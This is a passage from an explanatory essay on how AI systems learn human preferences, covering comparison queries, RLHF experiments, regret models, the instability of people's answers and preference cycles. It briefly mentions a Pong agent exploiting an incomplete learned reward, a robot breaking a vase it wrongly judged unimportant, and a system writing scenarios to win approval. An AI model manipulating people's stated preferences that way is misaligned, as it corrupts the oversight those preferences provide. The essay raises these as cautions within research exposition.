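| Rents €100 lower, or not, with votes in both | 73% | 73% | 0 bits |

Here one bit of information would be enough to identify the right candidate. Asking about rents alone is useless, because both candidates predict the same answer. The best question asks people to choose between votes and cheaper rents, because each candidate then makes a different answer more likely.

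Suppose the observer asks that question and Ana keeps the votes. This answer had a 73% chance under "votes matter" and a 27% chance under "results only", so the observer now puts the probability of "votes matter" at 73%. The estimated utility of voting, averaged over the two candidates, rises from 1 to 1.46. If a similar question brings the same answer, the probability rises to 88% and the estimate to 1.76. This assumes that Ana's slips on the two questions are independent, and that she would answer much the same way if asked again next month, which people don't always do.

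If Ana also cares about the old trees by the river, the observer will never learn this from the loop, because neither candidate includes trees and so no question about them looks informative. The observer's list of what might matter limits what can be learned from her answers, just as the list of possible biases did for Tom's observer.

### From video clips to imagined futures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned this loop into a practical way of training machines. The "futures" were one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or a program playing an Atari game. The system showed a contractor two clips at a time, and the contractor picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The system then trained a neural network to predict reward from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model and assuming that people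 answered at random 10% of the time. The robot or game-playing program practised earning that reward, which produced new behaviour to ask about.

On eight simulated tasks, robots trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

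To choose questions, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse. Continuing to ask questions during training mattered a great deal. When they asked all the questions at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had shown only part of what the game rewards, and the program later played in ways that nobody had judged.

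Since then, researchers have tried to learn more from each question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a person who has already shown a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. She may have carefully kept the cup away from the laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to her own body. An ordinary learning algorithm would mistake this inattention for a preference about that distance, then use its first few questions to correct the error.

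Their robot first estimates from the demonstrations which features she attended to. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the distance to her body, and assumes she cares very little about features that a language model classifies as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It then picks the pair of movements expected to give the most information, as in Ana's table. Because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the distance to her body, the two movements tend to differ in that distance.

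In simulations of two tasks, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, this beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, in which the robot sometimes named the feature it was unsure about. Both the better starting point and the explanation significantly improved the reward function the robot recovered. However, the participants were told the robot's goals beforehand, so the study measured how well they could convey preferences they had been given, not how well the method finds their own preferences.

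In the simulations, the explanations helped early on when one feature was neglected, but results later declined because simulated people who looked only at that feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others. A planner who knows that Ana wants votes, for example, still doesn't know how much rent she would pay for them. Some real participants had a similar complaint, and one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

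*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that asks people to compare invented futures. The method can be used when real behaviour can't be shown, as with a bad pandemic policy or a dangerous dose of insulin. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and together they draw up a short list of measurable features with a plausible range for each. For a pandemic, these might include the share of people in a critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The method then creates futures by choosing random values within those ranges. Among pairs that differ in at most two features, it asks about the one on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree most.

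Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two different objectives for each. In the most realistic test, a language model read a written description of the objective and made the comparisons. They scored each learned reward function by how well its ranking of 500 simulated histories matched the true ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For one insulin objective, the method scored 0.85, against 0.27 when a language model wrote a reward function directly from the same description. For the other insulin objective, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. On one traffic objective the method did worse, at about 0 against 0.27.

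When the answers came from the true objective instead, the method needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real histories. That result may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers had to translate the true objective into judgements of imaginary futures, and fitted the translation to the same 500 histories they used for scoring. No people made comparisons in any of these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined futures that may be physically impossible, such as one with a raging epidemic and empty hospitals.

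### What a comparison measures

Even when someone compares two clips of real behaviour, her answer can mean more than one thing. Most methods assume that she adds up the rewards within each clip and prefers the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she judges how far each clip falls short of the best that could have been done. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable effects,

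regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out in serious danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100:

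| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best total possible from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best total possible from the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Someone who adds up rewards should prefer the car heading for the wall, since nothing bad has happened yet, while someone who minimises regret should prefer the scrape, as most people probably would. If she picks the scrape and the learner models her as adding up rewards, it will infer that the scraping clip contained more reward, and may then treat scraping walls as good. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the general form of this error, in which the learner infers how good each action is compared with the best one available and treats that as the reward.

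Comparisons of total reward can also fail to show which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, it gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal forever. But if all the clips have the same number of steps, every total rises by the same amount, so someone who compares totals gives the same answers in both cases, and those answers don't show whether the robot should hurry or stay away. Regret changes, because the best course of action has changed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, and that comparisons of totals sometimes don't.

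The two assumptions also treat luck differently. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and refusing it pays 0. The gamble is worth taking on average, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher total will rank winning above refusing and refusing above losing with either prize, so her answers don't show whether she would want the gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers a sensible decision even when it turns out badly, so she would rank taking the gamble and losing above refusing it if the prize is 11, and below refusing it if the prize is 9.

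To see which assumption fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money on its way to a destination, then collected 1,812 comparisons of short routes from 50 people. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for the model based on totals and 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model typically gave the answers people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the totals model, so it still leaves a lot unexplained. It also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

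People may be able to answer in either way. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the layout of the questions can influence which way people answer, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores getting them to answer in the way the learner assumes.

Comparing complete futures avoids part of this problem. If two futures start from the same point and run to the end, and chance plays no role, then the best possible total reward from the start is the same for both, and no reward remains to be collected afterwards. Ranking them by regret then gives the same order as ranking them by total reward. If a description stops early, people may imagine different continuations or none at all.

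### Judging the end of humanity

Experiments on human extinction show how much it can matter whether people are asked to compare whole futures. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the near-total war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild and have a long future, while extinction would prevent that.

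Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on members of the public in Britain and the United States and on Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

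Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A "long-run" version kept the original outcomes but asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction. A "utopia" version said that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad:

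| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-run | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the lost future. They also tested 71 people who considered reducing such risks their most important cause. Of those who gave the usual ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the original version.

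The two largest increases need different interpretations. The utopia version changes what survival leads to, so someone with fixed preferences could consistently give a different answer. The long-run version describes the same three outcomes as the original and adds only something that most people could have worked out. The rise from 23% to 50% therefore suggests that many people had a preference about the long-run future that the plain question didn't bring to mind. But the instruction also told people what to think about, which some may have taken as a hint about the right answer, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

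Asking about differences was essential because 83% of the British control group ranked the outcomes in the same order. If no catastrophe has a utility of 1 and extinction 0, someone who finds extinction uniquely bad must give a catastrophe that kills 80% of people a utility above 0.5. Someone who gives it 0.3, and whose utilities also govern her choices between gambles, would rather toss a coin between no catastrophe and extinction than accept the 80% catastrophe for certain. Schubert and colleagues did not offer anyone this gamble. Many people who said that the deaths of the first 80% made the greater difference might refuse it, in which case their judgements of differences couldn't serve as utilities for risky decisions.

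Newer studies found that changing people's answer to one question about extinction need not change their answer to another. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in an American sample and 40% in a Chinese one. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But when both halves weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education and other causes on a scale from −3 to +3, their averages were similar, at 0.64 and 0.54. In a separate experiment, a short course in multiplying probabilities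 by stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

The format of the question also made a large difference. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and not derived from their other stated beliefs. For an observer who wants a utility function, the ranking seems the better evidence, because it required people to weigh extinction risk against other issues.

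### Short questions and long descriptions

The extinction experiments suggest that a bare question may fail to bring a preference to mind, while a fuller description may create one. Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* offers a way to handle this problem. Armstrong starts by observing that very few of a person's preferences are in her mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her political beliefs or taste in music, but she could bring them to mind at once if a friend asked. Similarly, much of a translator's knowledge comes to mind only when she sees a sentence to translate.

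Armstrong therefore defines a person's preferences partly by how she would react to short prompts. A prompt might be a friend's question, an email or something on television in the background. It leads her to picture two situations and judge one better. Her judgement counts even if she doesn't express it. A "one-step hypothetical" is a prompt about something she has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them.

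Armstrong also requires that the prompt be short and that it be the first one she receives in the period the observer is considering, perhaps a week. These restrictions are meant to limit how much a system can change her while it is trying to find out what she wants. Because only one prompt can come first, nobody could collect most of these reactions, and the system would mostly have to estimate how she would have reacted.

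A longer description gives the system more choices about what to include, and so more room to influence Ana. Her future without votes could truthfully say "Nobody has to sit through another planning meeting." It could also truthfully say that residents can no longer stop a motorway. Each sentence directs her attention, and if she had no view about town planning before, the chosen details may become the reasons for the view she forms. A system that selects details for the answers they produce could end up writing scenarios to win approval.

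A series of short questions can have the same effect. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that a questioner could ask a person one or perhaps two hypothetical questions about a violin before her attitude to it changed and tainted her later answers. A commenter asked whether the early answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually think about a subject more carefully as they go on. The early answers are closer to what she thought before anyone asked, while the later ones may be closer to what she would think after considering the matter properly. To decide which should count, we need a view about how far people's preferences should follow their own reflection.

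Another reader, Avturchin, asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make them up. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expects people to contradict themselves more on unfamiliar questions than on ordinary ones, depending on how and when they are asked, but he doesn't expect their answers to be random. If Ana keeps the votes whether the description mentions tedious meetings or motorways, her preference probably didn't come from the wording. If her answer changes, the observer has learned which considerations sway her but still doesn't know what she wants.

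### Reading preferences off the world

We can also learn about unstated preferences without asking questions, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* turns this idea, which the unbroken vase illustrated earlier, into an algorithm. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm considers all the ways a person with those rewards might have behaved in the past and adds up the probabilities of the ones that would have left the world as it is now. It then looks for the rewards that make the present state most likely.

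Suppose a robot finds an unbroken vase in a room that Alice has crossed ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 50% chance of knocking it over on each crossing, so the chance of finding it whole would be about 1 in 1,000. If she cares about it and walks around it, it is almost certain to be whole. The unbroken vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares about it, even though the robot never saw her move.

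The researchers tried the algorithm in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot had to cross a room with a toy train running round a track. A robot that avoided changing anything broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. The new algorithm inferred that Alice cared about the train being intact but not about where it was. In another world, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice had been picking them, and picked more.

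Even where the algorithm succeeded, it sometimes inferred more than the evidence supported. In a version where the train needed batteries, the robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was running. It correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put in the remaining battery. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the room would have looked nearly the same whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries.

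The researchers simplified these tests by telling the algorithm exactly how each world worked and which features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed these assumptions by training neural networks to pick out useful features and to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Their method reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it.

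The world also contains much that nobody wanted. A smoggy city doesn't show that its residents like smog, since each may prefer clean air but have little effect on it alone. The algorithm would have to model that situation correctly to avoid concluding that they like smog.

In one test the algorithm failed completely. The vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice, so she would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it. The robot inferred almost nothing about the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal. Oddly, it would have considered pasts with broken vases if it hadn't known where Alice started. Oxygen in the air poses the same problem. Nothing people ordinarily do could use it up, so its presence is no evidence that they want it, and an observer would have to ask them.

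## How stable people's answers are

An observer who gets only one answer to a question can't tell how firmly the person holds it. Suppose Ana picks the future with votes over the one with lower rents, but a week later she reads the same two descriptions and picks the lower rents. The observer has to explain why her answer changed before using either answer to estimate her utility function.

### Three readings of a changed answer

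Ana's preference may be fixed and her answers noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If the future with votes has a utility 1 higher than the alternative, she picks it 73% of the time. The probability that two independent answers disagree is then 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%.

Alternatively, Ana may have had no view about votes and rents until someone asked, and then formed one from whatever came to mind. Psychologists call this constructing a preference. Or she may have changed her mind, perhaps because a friend had to leave town when the rent went up.

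| Reading | What happens when the question is repeated | What averaging her answers gives |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary around the same rate, most of all when the options are close | A better estimate of her preference |
| Construction | Answers shift with the wording, the order and what she was just thinking about | The effect of the wordings the observer happened to use |
| Change of mind | Answers settle on the new side, and related answers move too | A blend of an old view and a new one |

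The order of the answers can help distinguish noise from a change in preference. Suppose the observer asks ten times and Ana picks votes over lower rents seven times. If the three exceptions are scattered, noise is a reasonable explanation, and the Bradley–Terry model puts votes 0.85 ahead. If they are the last three, she may now want lower rents, and an observer who averages all ten answers would then act on a preference she no longer has.

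### How often answers change

Some of the most detailed measurements come from choices about kidney transplants. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people online which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, but the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognise.

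In one contested pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. About 63% of answers favoured A. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, 12–14% of answers to the three contested pairs went against the person's usual choice. For the other three pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, 1% or less did. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. In the smaller study, with 19 people, 5–10% of answers to the pairs meant to be contested went against the person's usual choice.

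*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with far more people. The analysis covers the 404 participants who completed at least three of the five sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Each session included the six repeated pairs twice. On average, 6–20% of answers differed from the person's usual one, depending on the pair.

People's answers conflict more often than these percentages suggest. If 13% of someone's answers depart from her usual one, two of her answers picked at random will disagree about 23% of the time. The measure also makes people who guess look more consistent than they are. Someone who tosses a coin for each of six repeats has no usual answer, but whichever side comes up more often will account for 66% of her tosses on average, so she appears to depart from a usual answer only 34% of the time.

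People also change their answers when they judge chatbots. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had really asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons again:

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
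| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The other 32% weren't necessarily reversals, since people could also say that the two answers were about the same. The figures are rough because they come from only ten people. Still, the researchers thought the "slightly better" judgements were too unreliable for testing their model of people's preferences, and used only the stronger ones.

### Close calls

If instability is Bradley–Terry noise, it should be greatest where the options are nearly equal in utility. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. On the contested pairs, people were more stable when the two patients' estimated utilities were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Keswani and colleagues also found more instability on pairs that were harder for the person according to their model. The three-day retest fits this pattern too, but it had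 so few comparisons that the gap between 74% and 59% could easily be chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of this variation. In the larger kidney study, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds over answers that matched it. They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The variation seems to arise while people weigh the patients rather than when they click on an answer.

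This evidence fits noise well, but it also fits the idea that people construct their preferences as they answer. When two patients are evenly matched, whichever detail a person thinks of first could decide the answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary something that shouldn't matter and see whether answers change systematically with it.

### Changing the wording

A well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether wording affects people's choices. People choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same. Noise alone would not consistently favour one wording over the other.

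In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in two sets of ratings collected for AI research. They searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

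The PluriHarms figure should be interpreted with care because all 673 cases come from 100 people rating just seven pairs of requests. Also, in four of those pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning, people's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request phrased as a plan to maximise its power output, possibly because the second sounded like ordinary engineering.

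PRISM also contains exact repeats. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent repeats and attributed 57% to people having no real preference, as with the greeting. They attributed another 32% to people constructing a preference as they rated, often where an answer could be judged in more than one way. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. But the researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages don't show how often people contradict themselves. The classification also relied on judging whether each item gave people anything to have a preference about.

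### Swapping people's choices

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original experiments, participants looked at photos of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive, and researchers then secretly handed them the other photo. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and many explained a choice they hadn't made.

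Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped, using the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked why they preferred it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

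The explanations give a more mixed picture:

| What the person wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer on the page | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

The second row suggests that people often remembered why they had chosen, even though they didn't object. Only the third row is clear evidence of people making up reasons for choices they hadn't made. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

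The experiment shows that people's explanations don't reliably confirm their choices. It doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary, because Wu didn't ask anyone to repeat a comparison. People may fail to object because they don't reread the text or because they trust the website. Language models first sorted the explanations, although Wu reports that all the classifications were then checked by hand.

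In earlier experiments, when people accepted a swapped face as their own choice, the swap influenced their later choices. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, some people's voting intentions shifted. So a constructed preference can last, and after a while it may be impossible to distinguish from a change of mind.

### Watching people change their minds

Interviews can show people changing their minds as they explain a choice. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain how they would allocate kidneys. While giving their reasons, four of them changed their view on whether some detail mattered. One had ruled out considering how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, then got stuck on this while comparing two patients, "even though I said that shouldn't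 matter". The participant had realised that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life.

Six of the 20 people interviewed weren't confident in their judgements, and some said they needed to know more about the patients. Someone without that information may assume one thing today and another next week, so their choice changes even though their values stay the same. The interviews show how answers can change, but 20 people are too few to tell how common each kind of change is. Asking people for their reasons may also cause some of the changes.

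In the large kidney study, Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of mind without interviews. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then measured how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, as expected if people's views drift, but the correlation was only −0.12.

Disagreement between two fitted models is also weak evidence that a person has changed. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person disagreed on about 20% of all possible pairs. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models still disagreed on about 11%, because a single session doesn't contain enough choices to determine the rule.

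Keswani and colleagues then split their participants at the median on two measures, how steadily they answered repeated questions and how well their sessions' models agreed:

| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The cutoffs are the medians, so about half the people count as unsteady on each measure, however steady everyone is. The groups are more useful for comparing how people changed. Those with steady answers tended to rely on fewer details about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence of their preferences, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut, which would make those answers worse evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation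 is right, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures had the largest changes in how much weight they gave to different details. In three of four tests, a program trained on their answers from one session made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. A fixed preference with constant noise wouldn't produce that pattern, but either a change of mind or growing boredom would.

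### Choices about money

Economists and psychologists have argued about the same distinction for decades. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered Harvard students gambles ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. As the prize fell, the chance of winning rose slightly, and the students saw that chance as a slice of a disc rather than a number. Eight students chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

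One student took the larger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles. But when the two ends of the range were offered together, the student took the better chance of winning 85% of the time. Another student explained that small differences in the chance of winning hardly mattered, so they chose by prize, but the big difference between the ends did matter. Six of the eight students made circular choices like these, and Tversky found the pattern statistically significant for five. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 because they had shown signs of the pattern in a trial session, so the experiment shows that circular choices can happen, but not how common they are.

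Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that choice rates can form a cycle even when no single choice is inconsistent. They imagine an academic adviser who lets her student suggest two meeting places and picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places by distance changes from day to day. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

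Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether people's choices could come from a mixture of orderly rankings that varies over time. Such a mixture allows choices to vary a lot, but within limits. For example, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. They applied the test to 107 data sets, each containing choices from many people, and only four violated these limits significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

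*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews later reanalyses and replications of Tversky's results. Under a corrected version of his test, published in 1985, only one of the eight students showed a significant violation, but more accurate methods now find three. The mixture of rankings fits at least six of the eight. In four replications, however, about a quarter of the participants showed strong evidence against it. So a ranking that varies from moment to moment can explain most people's choices between these gambles, but a minority seem to compare options in a way no mixture of rankings reproduces.

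Other economists measure how closely a person's choices fit some utility function. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each to divide between two accounts, one of which would pay out at random. They scored the choices with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 if some utility function fits every choice. The earlier shopper who bought coffee and tea spent €10 each week when the other week's basket would have cost €8. To score her choices, we count a basket as rejected only if it cost less than a certain share of what she spent. Her choices stop contradicting each other once that share falls to 80%, so her score is 0.8. The Dutch average was about 0.88.

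A score like this measures whether the choices a person makes in one sitting are consistent with each other. It can't show whether her preferences will last, since she could score 1 today and 1 next year with two different utility functions. The score also depends on how many chances she had to contradict herself.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck let people judge their own inconsistencies. Participants said which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between gambles. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people changed their choices to fit the rule. Their original choices look like mistakes by their own standards, which is better evidence of noise than a changed answer alone. But people who revise a choice may also be forming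 a preference at that moment, or trying to look consistent.

### When averaging helps

Averaging over many people can produce very stable results even when individuals change their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbots' answers, then repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring if the instability is noise, but the halves would agree just as closely if a wording pushed most people the same way, because it would affect both halves.

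Even pure noise can distort the result. If one in five answers is reversed at random, someone who would have picked the better option 73% of the time picks it 64% of the time, and the inferred utility gap falls from 1 to 0.57. A gap of 3 falls to 1.2. The order stays the same, but the larger gap shrinks more, so the observer will underestimate how much the person cares about the things she cares about most. Collecting more answers with the same noise won't correct this, though a choice model that includes random reversals could.

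Wu found something similar when training reward models on a public collection of 160,800 comparisons. Reversing 10% of the judgements at random reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5. But reversing between a sixth and a third of the judgements, depending on the model, halved the gaps between the scores of better and worse answers, a change that a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice.

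Reversing the closest 30% of judgements harmed the models far more than reversing a random 30%, and nearly wiped out what they had learned. A wording or page layout that consistently favoured the worse answer could cause such reversals, and people seem easiest to sway on close calls. Ordinary noise couldn't cause them consistently, because at worst it makes close calls random.

There is some evidence that people who answer less consistently also give different answers on average. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever she thinks, and removing less consistent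 raters would give her ratings more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the resulting AI systems.

The observer could ask Ana again in different words and at different times, and record the order of her answers. If she wavers at about the same rate throughout, averaging her answers is reasonable. If her answer depends on the wording, asking more times won't help, and the observer might show her both descriptions together and ask which considerations she thinks should count. If she changes her answer and keeps to the new one, the observer should ask why, and then probably use the newer answers. Many people don't have the patience for this. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, only 29 of the 82 people recruited gave all 600 answers, and those who finish may well be steadier than those who drop out.

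## Choices that no single utility function fits

A town asks its residents whether an empty building should become an arcade, a bakery or a cinema, and they compare two options at a time. Two thirds prefer the arcade to the bakery, two thirds prefer the bakery to the cinema, and two thirds prefer the cinema to the arcade. Suppose everyone has thought about it and would answer the same way next month, so asking again wouldn't change the result. The town's answers form a preference cycle, so no utility function can reproduce them.

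In the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a utility gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The arcade's utility would have to be 0.69 above the bakery's, the bakery's 0.69 above the cinema's, and the cinema's 0.69 above the arcade's. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give this example and add up the three gaps, which come to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any utility function u, the gaps round a loop add up to zero:

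(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0

Each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An observer does best by giving all three options the same utility, which predicts a 50% split on every pair.

None of the residents has to be inconsistent for this to happen. Three people with these rankings are enough:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
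| Ana | Arcade | Bakery | Cinema |
| Ben | Bakery | Cinema | Arcade |
| Carla | Cinema | Arcade | Bakery |

Ana and Carla prefer the arcade to the bakery, Ana and Ben prefer the bakery to the cinema, and Ben and Carla prefer the cinema to the arcade. These majority preferences form a cycle, which is called Condorcet's paradox after the French philosopher who described it in the 1780s. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, they would produce such a cycle one time in 18.

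One person's choices can also form a cycle if she uses several criteria. Suppose Ana ranks the options by cost, by noise and by usefulness, and gets the three rankings in the table. If she always picks, of any two options, the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria, her choices will form a cycle. For reasons like this, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, warn against assuming that cycles are errors or noise.

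### Splitting choices into a ranking and a cycle

Jiang and colleagues' method, known as HodgeRank, finds the utilities that come closest to the observed choices and measures how much they leave unexplained. It minimises the sum, over all pairs that people compared, of

(number of comparisons) × (utility gap − observed log-odds)²

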